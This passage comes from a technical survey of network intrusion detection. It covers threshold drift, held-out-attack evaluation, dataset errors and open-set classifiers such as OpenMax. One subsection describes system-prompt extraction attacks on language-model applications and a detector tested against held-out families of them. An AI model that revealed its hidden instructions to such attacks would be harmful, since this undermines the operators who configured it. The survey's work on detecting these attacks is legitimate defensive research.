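A threshold is correct only for the traffic that the developer used to set it. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.1% of them exceed the threshold and cause false alarms. A company then adopts new software that raises the average score by 1. With the same detector and no attack, the false positive rate rises to 1.8%, so a million benign events a day produce about 18,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

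If the change is temporary and predictable, a separate threshold can help. *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026) tries this on a network of industrial machines, where some harmless variation in the traffic was causing false alarms. It collects the scores that raised alarms during this variation, some from benign traffic and some from attacks, and tests a new threshold just above each one. The higher threshold can suppress correct alarms along with false ones, and an attacker who knew when it applied could time an attack for that period.

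For lasting changes, developers can recalibrate the threshold on recent normal traffic without changing the model. The GOOSE study recommends doing this before using a detector on any new network. But if the new activity scores high because the model has never trained on it, raising the threshold also hides attacks with similar scores, so developers have to retrain the model.

Retraining brings back the risk that the model will learn to treat an intruder's traffic as normal. Leaving out high-scoring flows, as Mirsky and colleagues suggested, reduces that risk but also leaves out traffic from the new software, which was the reason for retraining. A person could check the excluded flows and put the harmless ones back, but this adds to the work the detector was supposed to reduce. Training only on recent data leaves out rare but normal events, such as an annual audit, so the model flags them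 when they return.

Regular retraining also allows an attacker to change what counts as normal. In 2000, Axelsson listed this among the weaknesses of anomaly detection. Suppose a detector retrains every week and flags any transfer more than 10% larger than the largest of the previous week. An intruder who increases a transfer by 5% a week never raises an alarm, and after a year the transfer is more than 12 times its original size. Running last year's model alongside the new one would expose the growth, but the old model would also flag harmless changes the company had made since.

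## Tests on attacks held out of training

Because nobody can test a detector on attacks that don't exist yet, researchers keep some known attacks out of its training data and check whether it catches them. Much of the evidence about zero-day detection comes from these tests, and small decisions about how to run them can reverse the result.

### The standard test

The usual procedure withholds one attack class at a time:

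1. Remove every flow of one attack class from the training data.
2. Train the model on benign traffic and the remaining attack classes.
3. Test it on data that include the held-out class, and record how many of that class's flows raise an alarm.
4. Put the class back and repeat with the next one.

Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, call the result the zero-day detection rate:

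zero-day detection rate = held-out flows that raise an alarm / all held-out flows

Holding out each class in turn from a dataset with nine attack classes requires nine separately trained models and gives nine detection rates. Readers need all nine rates because an overall score can hide a failure. One held-out class, Fuzzers, consists of attacks that send a program large amounts of random input to make it crash. A neural network missed 80% of the Fuzzers flows, yet its accuracy on the whole test set was 96.9% because most of the test set was benign.

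A one-class detector trains on no attacks, so every attack class is new to it and one training run is enough to test it on all of them. Hindy and colleagues tested their autoencoder this way.

### How the test can mislead

Removing an attack class from the training data by name can leave similar attacks behind. *Zero-day DDoS Attack Detection* (2022) gives an example from DARPA 1998, the source of the 1999 contest data. The training data include an attack that overloads a web server with requests containing many slashes, and the test data add one that does so with requests containing many headers. The paper raises the question of whether catching the second attack should count as zero-day detection.

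Attacks that seem similar to an analyst may not be close together in the data. Sarhan and colleagues describe an experiment that used the many-headers attack and a scanning tool as unseen attacks. A decision tree had an overall accuracy of only 13.6%, and the method designed for the task reached 34.7%.

It is safer to withhold whole groups of related attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* sorts attacks into families, such as floods or password guessing, and removes one family at a time. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* instead withholds a whole attack campaign. One campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, which a random split divides between the training and test sets. Withholding the campaign prevents this. It can also test detection of new tools within a known attack class,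 because some of the withheld days contain flooding or password-guessing tools that appear on no other day.

Tuning can also spoil the test. A researcher who tries fifty networks and reports the one that best detects the held-out class, or who chooses a threshold using that class, has used it to build the detector, even if the training data contained no flows from it. Wilkie and colleagues avoid this by choosing each model's settings through cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and checks the result on the rest.

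In extreme cases, the detector's own rule defines the correct answers. In *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System*, Hossain, Turja and colleagues (2026) report a zero-day detection rate of 93.94%. They withhold some attack classes, but their final evaluation labels a flow "zero-day" if its distance score reaches the 80th percentile. The 93.94% therefore measures agreement with a distance rule. In an earlier step, the best of their three distance measures had an AUROC of only 0.505. They attribute this to the imbalance between attacks and benign flows, but AUROC compares random pairs of one attack and one benign flow, so the imbalance can't explain a value near chance.

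A held-out class can also be too small to measure detection reliably. The corrected version of CICIDS2017, the dataset Hindy and colleagues used, contains only 11 Heartbleed flows. A detector that catches 76% of such flows in the long run would still catch all 11 about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on this class is compatible with missing nearly a quarter of future Heartbleed flows. This calculation assumes the flows are independent. If they came from one tool during one attack, they are probably very similar, and the evidence is even weaker. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* leaves out Heartbleed and a class of 36 infiltration flows because they are too small.

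### Faults in the datasets

The 1999 contest data, usually called KDD'99, contain many duplicate records, so a model can score well by recognising a few repetitive flood attacks. NSL-KDD removes the duplicates but keeps the same simulated traffic from the 1990s.

Researchers still use NSL-KDD. *Jev-IDS* (2026) concedes that the dataset does not reflect contemporary traffic but uses it for comparison with earlier work. Its test sample has 1,126 attack flows, 300 of which belong to attack types missing from training. The detectors assign each flow one of five broad labels: normal, denial of service, probe, and two kinds of unauthorised access. They can therefore correctly label a new type of flood as denial of service, so the test mostly measures whether a detector generalises within familiar categories.

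CICIDS2017 has newer attacks but had serious errors of its own. Goldschmidt and Chudá list duplicated packets and features, badly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels. Many of the errors came from CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the recorded packets into flows. *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) reports that a timing flaw could swap a flow's source and destination. The program also failed to end a flow at a TCP reset, a message that abruptly ends a connection.

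These errors can raise or lower the detection rate measured on held-out attacks. If the software cuts attack connections into odd fragments, a classifier can learn to recognise the fragments, and it may then flag a held-out attack because the software fragmented its flows in the same way. If some of the held-out attack's flows remain in the training data under a benign label, the classifier learns to classify them as benign.

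Two groups went back to the original packets. One repaired CICFlowMeter and produced Improved CIC-IDS2017. The other wrote a replacement, LycoSTand, and produced LYCOS-IDS2017 (Lycos2017).

Corrected data still need cleaning. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* started with about 2.1 million flows from the improved version and removed 384,774 (18%) that were either exact duplicates or identical flows with different labels. Only 104 web-attack flows remained. The paper counts flows marked "attempted" as benign, while another study discussed below deletes them.

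*Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) adds that even the repaired CICFlowMeter handles long connections differently from standard monitoring equipment, which closes a connection's record after a set time and starts another, even if the connection is still active. CICFlowMeter has no such rule, so a classifier trained on its flows could receive quite different rows for the same long connection on a company's network.

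### Heartbleed and SQL injection

Wilkie and colleagues' test shows how much the result depends on which attacks are in the training set. They used Lycos2017, which has 1,789,954 flows, more than a million of them benign, in 14 classes. They put half of each class in the training set and half in the test set, except for Heartbleed and SQL injection, which appeared only in the test set. SQL injection inserts database commands into text submitted to a website. They trained each model 20 times and averaged the results.

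The supervised network learned to separate benign flows from 11 known attack classes. On those classes, its average AUROC was 0.9996, compared with 0.857 for the autoencoder. The table gives the results for the two held-out classes, with FPR@95 averaged over both.

| Method | Trains on known attacks? | AUROC, Heartbleed | AUROC, SQL injection | Mean FPR@95 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Supervised network | yes | 0.072 | 0.996 | 50.0% |
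| Siamese network | yes | 0.692 | 0.997 | 16.6% |
| RENOIR | yes | 0.781 | 0.992 | 18.3% |
| Wilkie and colleagues' model | yes | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.53% |
| Autoencoder | no | 0.995 | 0.686 | 18.5% |
| DUAD | no | 0.987 | 0.884 | 11.9% |
| One-class support vector machine | no | 0.993 | 0.745 | 17.7% |
| Deep SVDD | no | 0.986 | 0.718 | 34.8% |
| Isolation forest | no | 0.955 | 0.722 | 38.4% |

A Siamese network learns to place flows of the same class close together. RENOIR uses one autoencoder for benign traffic and another for attacks. DUAD is an autoencoder that repeatedly removes outliers from its training data. Wilkie and colleagues' own model trains on known attacks but scores each flow by its distance from benign traffic.

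The supervised network generally scored Heartbleed as more benign than ordinary traffic, with an AUROC of 0.072. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC for Heartbleed to 0.928 but reduce it for SQL injection to 0.004, and a security team could not know which attacks needed the reversal.

The autoencoder's high AUROC shows that the Heartbleed flows were far from normal, and a classifier can easily misread such flows. In the earlier worked example, a small weight on outgoing bytes decided the label of the stolen database, and something similar may have happened here. If large values of some feature were more common in benign traffic than in the known attacks, the classifier would have learned to treat them as a sign of benign traffic, and an extreme value would have made Heartbleed look very benign. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

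SQL injection is different because the training data still included two similar attacks, password guessing through a web page and cross-site scripting, which plants code in a website to run in visitors' browsers. All three attacks reach a web application through ordinary web requests. The supervised network separated both known web attacks from benign traffic with an AUROC of 0.998, and what it learned from them apparently helped it detect SQL injection.

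The autoencoder could not learn from those examples. Its AUROC was only 0.80 on each of the two known web attacks, so web attacks look fairly normal in this dataset. The other methods fit the same pattern. All four that trained on known attacks exceeded 0.99 on SQL injection, and none of the five that trained only on benign traffic reached 0.89. Wilkie and colleagues attribute the supervised network's poor average to overfitting on known attacks and do not discuss the related web attacks. Withholding all three web attacks together would test whether the related attacks explain the result. If they do, the supervised network should do much worse on SQL injection.

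The averages hide large differences between the two held-out classes. The supervised network's mean AUROC of 0.534 is close to random guessing, but the network was nearly perfect on one class and almost perfectly wrong on the other. Its mean FPR@95 of 50.0% is the average of 99.4% for Heartbleed and 0.6% for SQL injection. The autoencoder's 18.5% is the average of 2.3% and 34.7% for the same two classes.

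The model with a mean FPR@95 of 0.53% did well on both attacks, and its result is by far the best in the table. But calculating FPR@95 requires choosing the threshold using the held-out attack itself. A company would have to set the threshold on benign traffic before the attack arrived, without knowing how much of the attack it would catch.

The numbers of flows are also tiny. Wilkie and colleagues report that the smallest class in Lycos2017 has 11 flows but don't name it. It is probably Heartbleed, which has 11 flows in the other corrected version of the same recording. Catching ten of 11 is only 91%, so FPR@95 requires catching all 11 and depends entirely on the one that looks most normal. Averaging over 20 runs doesn't help, because each run trains a new model but tests it on the same flows. The supervised network's failure is too large for one odd flow to explain, but the difference between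 0.995 and 0.996 on Heartbleed means very little.

Hindy and colleagues' autoencoder caught only 29% of flows from the same recorded Heartbleed attack while flagging 4.8% of benign flows, whereas Wilkie and colleagues' autoencoder caught at least 95% while flagging 2.3%. Hindy and colleagues' study used 18 features and predates the corrected datasets. The way software builds flows and chooses features can therefore determine whether the same attack looks normal or extreme.

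### Detection rates for each held-out attack

Sarhan and colleagues found the same dependence on features across more attacks. They tested a neural network and a random forest on UNSW-NB15, a laboratory dataset with nine attack classes. They then repeated the test on the same traffic with a different set of 43 features in NetFlow, a standard format for flow records. The models classified flows only as attack or benign, and they flagged at most about 0.6% of benign flows. The table gives the percentage of flows detected when each class was held out.

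| Held-out class | Network, original features | Forest, original features | Network, NetFlow features | Forest, NetFlow features |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Fuzzers | 20 | 15 | 76 | 51 |
| Exploits | 90 | 94 | 81 | 59 |
| Generic | 96 | 59 | 100 | 99 |
| Analysis | 84 | 81 | 88 | 88 |
| Reconnaissance | 92 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Denial of service | 93 | 97 | 91 | 94 |
| Shellcode | 97 | 91 | 99 | 96 |
| Backdoor | 99 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
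| Worms | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Classifiers can catch many attacks from classes missing from training. Most detection rates are above 80%, and the four column averages range from 81% to 92%. But changing the features raised the network's detection of Fuzzers from 20% to 76% and lowered the forest's detection of Exploits from 94% to 59%. Both classes were missing from training in both tests, so a class's absence from training doesn't determine its detection rate by itself.

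Sarhan and colleagues explain the differences with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the values in one dataset must move to match another. For each held-out class, they compared the training data with the test data on every feature and averaged the distances. With the original features, most classes had a distance of about 0.2, Fuzzers and Exploits about 0.5, and Generic about 1.0. They conclude that classifiers detect a new attack well when its features resemble those of known attacks.

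The numbers only partly support the general idea, though it is sensible. Generic had the largest distance, yet the network detected 96% of Generic attacks. Exploits had the same distance as Fuzzers, and both models detected at least 90% of Exploits attacks.

The measure also depends on the held-out class's share of the test data. Suppose all known traffic has the value 0 on some feature and the held-out class has the value 1. The distance is 0.5 if the class makes up half the test data, but 0.01 if it makes up 1%, even though its flows are just as different. A rare attack can therefore seem close to the training data when it is not.

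The choice of withheld classes also matters. *A Comprehensive Study of Supervised Machine Learning Models for Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2025) also uses UNSW-NB15, but withholds its four rarest attack classes together: worms, shellcode, backdoor and analysis. Choosing rare classes is reasonable, since new attacks have few examples. But the models in Sarhan and colleagues' tests caught at least 81% of each of these classes, so a test on those four alone would not show the problem with Fuzzers.

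Sarhan and colleagues' models, like those in Wilkie and colleagues' comparison above, only separate attacks from benign traffic, so none of these results shows which attack name a classifier would give an unseen attack. The smart-device study described earlier did record the wrong labels, and most were concentrated in two classes. A similar breakdown for held-out attacks would show whether analysts are likely to receive a useful alarm or a misleading one.

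### Whole families and many models

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports much worse results than Sarhan and colleagues. On the improved CICIDS2017, its four classifiers caught at least 99.9% of known attacks at a false positive rate of about 1%. Averaged over six held-out families, detection fell to 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it), and 25.8% and 22.8% for two neural networks. The different dataset may explain some of the gap, but withholding whole families also removes from training many closely related attacks that would help the classifiers. The averages weight each family equally, although the web-attack family had only 32 test flows.

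The study's original plan was to build artificial zero-day attacks by altering known ones. It included the held-out families only to check that the artificial attacks behaved like new ones, which they did not. The alterations could change packet sizes, timing and other features under an attacker's control, typically by up to a factor of about two. Even in the worst case, the classifiers caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered attacks. Because these are variants of known attacks, catching them is little evidence that a classifier can catch unseen classes.

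The largest comparison, *Which Algorithm can Detect Unknown Attacks?* by Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues, tested 47 algorithms on 11 datasets. The researchers removed one attack category at a time from the training data, producing 58 altered training sets in addition to the 11 originals. Fourteen of the algorithms were supervised, including four deep neural networks. The other 33 were unsupervised methods and ensembles of them, which trained on the same rows without labels. The experiments took about six weeks to run.

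The supervised algorithms caught between 16% and 40% of held-out attacks on average, and the unsupervised ones between 50% and 65%. XGBoost, the best supervised algorithm overall, caught 82% of all attacks but only 38% of the held-out ones. The best unsupervised method, an ensemble based on FastABOD, caught 76% of all attacks and 65% of the held-out ones. FastABOD measures the angles between a flow and pairs of its neighbours. If the neighbours all lie in roughly the same direction, the flow is probably outside the data.

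Zoppi and colleagues also compared the algorithms using a score that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. XGBoost did better when few of the attacks were unknown, and the ensemble usually did better once unknown attacks made up more than about 10% of the test set. That threshold is hard to use because a company doesn't know what share of next month's traffic will come from unknown attacks.

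The unsupervised methods' large advantage on unseen attacks comes partly from the number of false alarms they were allowed. Zoppi and colleagues note that these methods raise many false alarms, and they chose each algorithm's settings by an overall score rather than a fixed false positive rate. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* limited an autoencoder and an isolation forest to flagging 1% of benign flows, the same limit it set for its classifiers, and found that the two detectors did not make up for the classifiers' losses on held-out attack families.

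### Other networks and newer attacks

Holding out a class changes the attack but keeps the same network, devices and recording software, which can also change in real use. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tried a mild form of such change by training on the earliest 70% of each class's flows and testing on the latest 30%. The whole recording covers only five days, yet the false positive rate rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6% in the three classifiers tested. Average detection of held-out families also fell, from 76.2% to 69.6% for the random forest and from 25.8% to 18.2% for one of the neural networks.

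A cross-dataset test measures how well a classifier trained on one dataset performs on another. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* does this with CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, using only the features and labels they share. The same institute produced both datasets with the same flow software, so this test is easier than moving a classifier from a laboratory to a company. A failure in a cross-dataset test is also hard to interpret, because the cause could be the new network, a different tool or a new attack.

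Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating these causes in *ConCap*. Their tool, also called ConCap, runs an attack between isolated containers, which are lightweight software environments that each act like a separate computer, and records and labels the traffic. They first trained classifiers on password guessing from the corrected 2017 and 2018 datasets, then tested them on the same attack generated by ConCap. The classifiers caught between 86% and 100% of it, so the change of environment did fairly little harm to detection of a known attack.

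They then trained five classifiers on all the attacks in each dataset. They used ConCap to run exploits for three vulnerabilities published in 2024, affecting a printing system, a map server and a widely used code library. The classifiers caught 99.9% of known attacks, with 0.1% false alarms. The table gives their average detection rates on the new exploits.

| Vulnerability | Trained on 2017 data | Trained on 2018 data |
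|--|--|--|
| OpenPrinting CUPS (CVE-2024-47177) | 20.5% | 55.0% |
| GeoServer (CVE-2024-36401) | 19.9% | 21.4% |
| GNU C Library (CVE-2024-2961) | 11.2% | 1.1% |

These are real exploits for flaws that became public years after the training data was collected, so this test resembles a zero-day attack more closely than withholding a class of floods does. Individual classifiers again differed widely from the average. For GeoServer, the 2017 classifiers had a mean of 0.199 and a standard deviation of 0.399, almost exactly the values that would result if one of the five caught every flow and the other four caught none. A company that happened to choose the right classifier would have detected the attack, but it could not have used the results on known attacks to identify that classifier.

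Verkerken and colleagues present this as a demonstration of their tool and do not claim that it generalises. They collected 6,720 flows from only three exploits, running each under 320 network conditions. Repeating an exploit over a slower connection helps check that a result is stable, but it doesn't add a new kind of attack.

*Zero-day DDoS Attack Detection* describes a 2014 study that tested Snort, which uses hand-written signatures, on 183 attacks newer than its rules. Snort detected 17% of them, or about 8% after a correction for false alarms. Even hand-written rules can therefore catch some later attacks, so a learned detector should beat that rate before anyone credits it with a special ability to find new ones.

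### An example from language models

Researchers also test detectors on held-out attack families outside network security. Many applications built on language models give the model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and attackers try to make the model reveal them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector called AdvGuard on four families of these attacks. The paper removes one family at a time from both the training and validation data, so the held-out family cannot influence the detector's settings.

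AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks and raised no false alarms. Each test had about 2,000 inputs, half of them benign. This is far better than the results on network traffic, and the attack families are large enough to measure a detection rate. However, all four families have the same goal, so they may share features that a more novel attack would lack. Zero false alarms among 1,000 benign inputs is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

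### What a held-out class can stand in for

Holding out a class tests a model on an attack it never trained on, but not on one that was unknown when the dataset was made, because the designers chose what to record with known attacks in mind. The 1999 contest data include a count of failed logins partly because the designers expected password guessing. If a researcher withholds password guessing from training, that count can still help detect it. A real zero-day attack might leave clear traces only in something that nobody thought to measure.

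The attack classes in a dataset are a selection of those that researchers could launch and label in a laboratory. Sarhan and colleagues' network caught an average of 85.5% of held-out attacks with the original features, but that average is not the probability of detecting the next new attack. Eight of the nine rates were above 80% and one was 20%, and no one knows which group the next attack will resemble. Testing on millions of flows doesn't remove this uncertainty, because those flows come from only nine held-out attack classes.

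For the same reason, a clear failure is usually more informative than a success. The Fuzzers result shows that a classifier with high overall accuracy can miss most of an unseen class. A high detection rate on another class shows only that the attack shared useful features with the training attacks, or stood out from the benign traffic on that network.

A company can get more relevant evidence by setting a threshold on its own benign traffic and then running a recent exploit against a test machine on its network. This avoids the problem of moving between networks and shows how many false alarms the threshold causes. But the test still uses a published exploit, and an attacker with an unknown flaw could check the attack against common detectors before using it.

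## Classifiers that can answer "unknown"

Open-set recognition for network traffic is meant to name familiar attacks and report when an attack matches none of them. The simplest method is to answer "unknown" when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, but low confidence mainly reflects doubt about which known label applies. More elaborate methods collect separate evidence about whether any known label applies.

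### An anomaly detector in front of a classifier

The most direct design uses two stages. An anomaly detector trained on benign traffic allows ordinary flows and sends unusual ones to a second stage. That stage compares each flow with the known classes and either gives it a known label or rejects it as unknown.

Let *d* be the share of a new attack's flows that the detector flags, *u* the share of flagged flows that the second stage rejects as unknown, and *b* the share of the remaining flagged flows that the second stage labels benign. The table shows the four possible outcomes, using invented rates of *d* = 0.9, *u* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5.

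| Outcome for a new attack | Probability | Flows out of 1,000 |
|--|--|--|
| Detector finds it normal, no alarm | 1 − d | 100 |
| Detector flags it, second stage answers "unknown" | d × u | 720 |
| Detector flags it, second stage names the wrong attack | d × (1 − u) × (1 − b) | 90 |
| Detector flags it, second stage labels it benign | d × (1 − u) × b | 90 |

Two stages that are right 90% and 80% of the time give the right answer only 72% of the time. The second stage also dismisses 90 flows that the detector had caught. Multiplying the rates works only if *u* is measured on flagged flows. Flows that the detector rates as very unusual are probably also the easiest to reject, so rates from two separate tests may not multiply this way.

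Removing the benign label from the second stage prevents the fourth outcome, but the second stage then can't correct the detector's false alarms. *MI²DAS* (Lian and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested such a design on traffic from industrial devices, with 14 types of attack. The detector caught every attack in the test but also flagged 9.5% of normal flows. The second stage would then label each of those normal flows as a known attack or as "unknown". With a million benign events a day, that would mean about 95,000 false alarms.

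For the second stage, they tried many ways of dividing the attacks into known and unseen types. Local outlier factor rejected 88% of unseen attacks on average. A Gaussian mixture model was better at recognising known attacks, but it still accepted only 81% of them. No single system achieved both rates. A random forest then named the attacks with about 95% accuracy, so with the mixture model, about 77% of known attacks would get the right name.

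*A Scalable Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System for Internet of Vehicles* (2025) describes an earlier design with a third stage to reduce false alarms. If a flow matches no known attack, the system compares the flow's original anomaly score with a second threshold to decide whether it is an attack. This only helps if the second threshold is stricter than the first.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax changes only the last step of an ordinary classifier, so it can work with an already trained network. It assumes that members of a class produce a typical pattern of logits. For example, a picture of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks. An input with a high hammerhead logit but without the rest of the pattern is suspicious.

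The preparation takes two steps:

1. For each known class, average the logits of the training examples that the network classified correctly. This gives the class mean.
2. Measure the distance from each of those examples to the class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.

The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. It gives the probability that a new distance is too large for the class:

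outlier probability = 1 − exp(−((distance − τ) / λ)^κ)

The values of τ, λ and κ come from the fit, and the probability is zero for distances below τ. With τ = 1, λ = 1 and κ = 2, the probability is 0.22 at a distance of 1.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 3.

A new input then goes through three more steps:

1. Find the classes with the highest logits, and calculate the outlier probability for each.
2. Multiply each of these logits by (1 − rank weight × outlier probability). If the method adjusts α classes, the rank weight is (α − 1)/α for the top class, (α − 2)/α for the next, and so on.
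3. Add up everything taken from the logits and make the total the logit of a new class, "unknown". Apply softmax to all the classes, including this one.

The algorithm printed in the original paper has step 2 backwards, so it would shrink the logits of the most typical inputs. The version above follows the paper's explanation and is close to the one *VAEMax* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies to network attacks.

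The small classifier from the earlier worked example, with its benign, flood and scan classes, shows the effect. We use the Weibull values above for every class and adjust all three logits.

| New attack | Original logits: benign, flood, scan | Unknown logit | OpenMax answer |
|--|--|--|--|
| Worm at (9, 2) | 3, 18, 4 | 13.3 | unknown, 0.999 |
| Attack at (4, 4) | 3, 8, 8 | 8 | unknown, 0.93 |
| Attack at (0.2, 0.1) | 3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.13 | benign, 0.85 |
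| Stolen database | 3, 0, 0 | 0 | benign, 0.87 |

OpenMax rejects the worm, which the plain classifier had labelled a flood with near certainty. But it can't detect the database theft, because its logits are exactly those of a typical benign connection. Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only when distance is measured between logits.

"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" predicts that OpenMax will miss new classes that closely resemble known ones, and recommends using a confidence threshold alongside it. On 80,000 images, including 15,000 from unseen categories and 15,000 artificial ones made to fool a network, OpenMax handled 3,450 more correctly than the best confidence threshold, a gain of about 4 percentage points.

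### OpenMax and its rivals on network attacks

Deep Open Classification (DOC) replaces softmax with a separate output for each class, calculated as 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)). Each output is between 0 and 1, and the outputs don't have to sum to one. Training treats each class as its own yes-or-no question. If every output is below its threshold, the system rejects the input.

Soltani, Ousat and colleagues (2021), in *An Adaptable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System to Zero-Day Attacks*, tested both methods on packet contents from CICIDS2017. They trained each model on four known classes, then tested it on one that was not in its training data. The table gives the average percentage of flows that each method rejected, and the known class that OpenMax most often assigned to the attack when it failed to reject it. GoldenEye, Hulk and SlowLoris are tools for overloading web servers.

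| Held-out attack | OpenMax | DOC | Most common wrong label with OpenMax |
|--|--|--|--|
| Port scan | 98 | 84 | SlowLoris |
| Botnet | 49 | 45 | GoldenEye or Hulk (tied) |
| Hulk | 37 | 31 | GoldenEye |
| Distributed flood | 31 | 32 | GoldenEye |
| Password guessing, FTP | 31 | 39 | SlowLoris |
| Cross-site scripting | 30 | 32 | Password guessing, web |
| Password guessing, web | 29 | 23 | Cross-site scripting |
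| Password guessing, SSH | 23 | 31 | Distributed flood |

Both methods accepted most flows from most new attacks as known, but the wrong labels were often informative. A new flood usually got the name of another flood, and a new web attack the name of another web attack, so an analyst would start by investigating roughly the right kind of attack. SSH password guessing was an exception because its most common wrong label was the name of a flood. "Benign" was not among the two most common wrong labels for any attack, but some models did not have it as a known class.

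Soltani and colleagues also gave each known class its own one-class support vector machine, which used features from an autoencoder. In tests without benign traffic, this method rejected more flows than OpenMax did for nine of the 11 new attacks. When web password guessing was new, for example, the method rejected 67% of its flows, compared with 26% for OpenMax. It did worse than OpenMax on SlowLoris and port scans, rejecting only 49% of the scans while OpenMax rejected 97%. It was also less accurate on every known attack. When web password guessing was a known class, the method's accuracy was 70%, compared with 88% for OpenMax.

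Qiu and colleagues add a second check after OpenMax. Each known class gets its own variational autoencoder, which encodes a flow as a range of possible codes and rebuilds it from a random sample from that range. If OpenMax labels a flow as a flood but the flood autoencoder rebuilds it poorly, the system rejects it as unknown. The default threshold is the 96th percentile of the errors on that class's training data, so this check alone would reject about 4% of familiar flows, or 40,000 of a million benign flows. Qiu and colleagues also had to weaken OpenMax's adjustment, because otherwise it labelled every flow unknown. One likely reason is that the unknown class receives the scores taken from all the other classes, so it can easily end up with the highest score.

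### How much a missed unknown costs

A classifier that rejects unknown inputs nearly always rejects some known ones too, so the choice of method depends on how harmful each error is. Cruz and colleagues measured this trade-off with support vector machines on the 1999 contest data, with each named attack as a class.

The two classifiers turned scores into probabilities in different ways. The ordinary one used Platt calibration, an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% as an input moves deeper into a class's region, even if the input is far from any training data. The Weibull-calibrated support vector machine, or W-SVM, used extreme value theory to make the probability fall towards zero away from the training data. It labelled an input "unknown" if the probability was low for every class.

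With no option to reject, the ordinary classifier was slightly more accurate, at 91.1% against 90.1%. Once both could reject inputs below a threshold, they tied at 91.5%. Known classes dominated the test data, which left little room for the W-SVM's advantage to appear. Cruz and colleagues therefore gave the two kinds of input explicit weights:

weighted accuracy = (1 − w) × accuracy on known classes + w × accuracy on unseen classes

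The ordinary classifier did better when *w* was zero, but the W-SVM was ahead by the time *w* reached 7%. If the two were level at 7%, the W-SVM's lead on unseen classes would be about 13 times its deficit on known ones (0.93 / 0.07). A team that considers a missed new attack much worse than a mislabelled old one should therefore prefer the W-SVM, even if new attacks are rare. Cruz and colleagues present the experiment as a check of the theory, because the dataset is too old to represent a modern network.

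### An extra class and stand-in attacks

Developers can also add a "none of these" class and train it on stand-in examples from outside the known classes. In intrusion detection, this idea goes back to at least 2001. The survey *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (2020) cites a paper from that year by Fan and colleagues on using artificial anomalies to detect both known and unknown intrusions.

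The easiest substitute for unknown attacks is random data. *usfAD Based Effective Unknown Attack Detection Focused IDS Framework* (2024) trained a random forest on ordinary data plus uniform random rows labelled as attacks. On artificial data with two features, this forest caught an attack withheld from training better than a standard forest did. But real flows have many more features. Splitting each of 40 features into "low" and "high" gives about a trillion combinations, and any practical number of random rows would leave nearly all of them empty.

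Noise did not help with images either. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), a network quickly memorised the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. Training a network to have low confidence on real images from a large, varied collection worked much better, raising one detector's AUROC from 0.634 to 0.906 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

However, the stand-ins may not resemble future attacks. *BootOOD* (2025) raises this problem for images, especially when new classes differ from known ones only in fine details. It adds that training on many kinds of outlier can reduce accuracy on the known classes.

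Some of the best results come from tests in which the system has already trained on some of the "unknown" classes. Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024), in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, trained one network to separate known images from stand-ins for unknown ones, and another to name the known ones. The stand-ins came from half of the unknown classes. In one test, the known classes were animals and the unknown ones were vehicles, so the first network had already trained on vehicles. Its AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.748 for a largest-logit method without stand-ins. With a much more varied set of 180 unknown classes, the gain was smaller, from 0.629 to 0.724. Security teams can't train a detector this way because they don't have examples of half of next year's attacks.

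Soltani and colleagues tried a version of this on network traffic. They trained DOC with a fifth class for which all four outputs should be low, then tested it on a different held-out attack. Across 11 attacks, the average rejection rate rose from 41% to 55%. The gain is useful, but the system still accepted nearly half of the new attack flows, and the stand-ins came from the same dataset as the test attacks.

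Training on stand-ins also doesn't control how the network behaves far from all the data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues show in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024) that a network trained to have low confidence on outliers can become confident again further out. They fix this by calculating the extra class's logit from the squares of the network's features, with positive weights. The other logits grow in proportion to the features, so the extra class's logit eventually overtakes them.

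Suppose the flood logit is 2*g*, where *g* is a feature of the network, and the extra logit is 0.1*g*² − 5. At *g* = 9, the flood logit is 18 and the extra logit is only 3.1. The extra logit becomes larger at about *g* = 22, and at *g* = 30 it is 85 while the flood logit is 60. The proof guarantees that such a point exists in almost any direction, but not that real attacks lie beyond it. Rashid and colleagues therefore still train the extra class on stand-ins to detect unfamiliar inputs closer to the data.

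### Using known attacks to learn what is benign

Wilkie and colleagues instead trained CLAD, their model that did well on both Heartbleed and SQL injection, to learn only what benign traffic looks like, with known attacks as examples of what to exclude. They then extended it to name known attacks and reject unknown ones.

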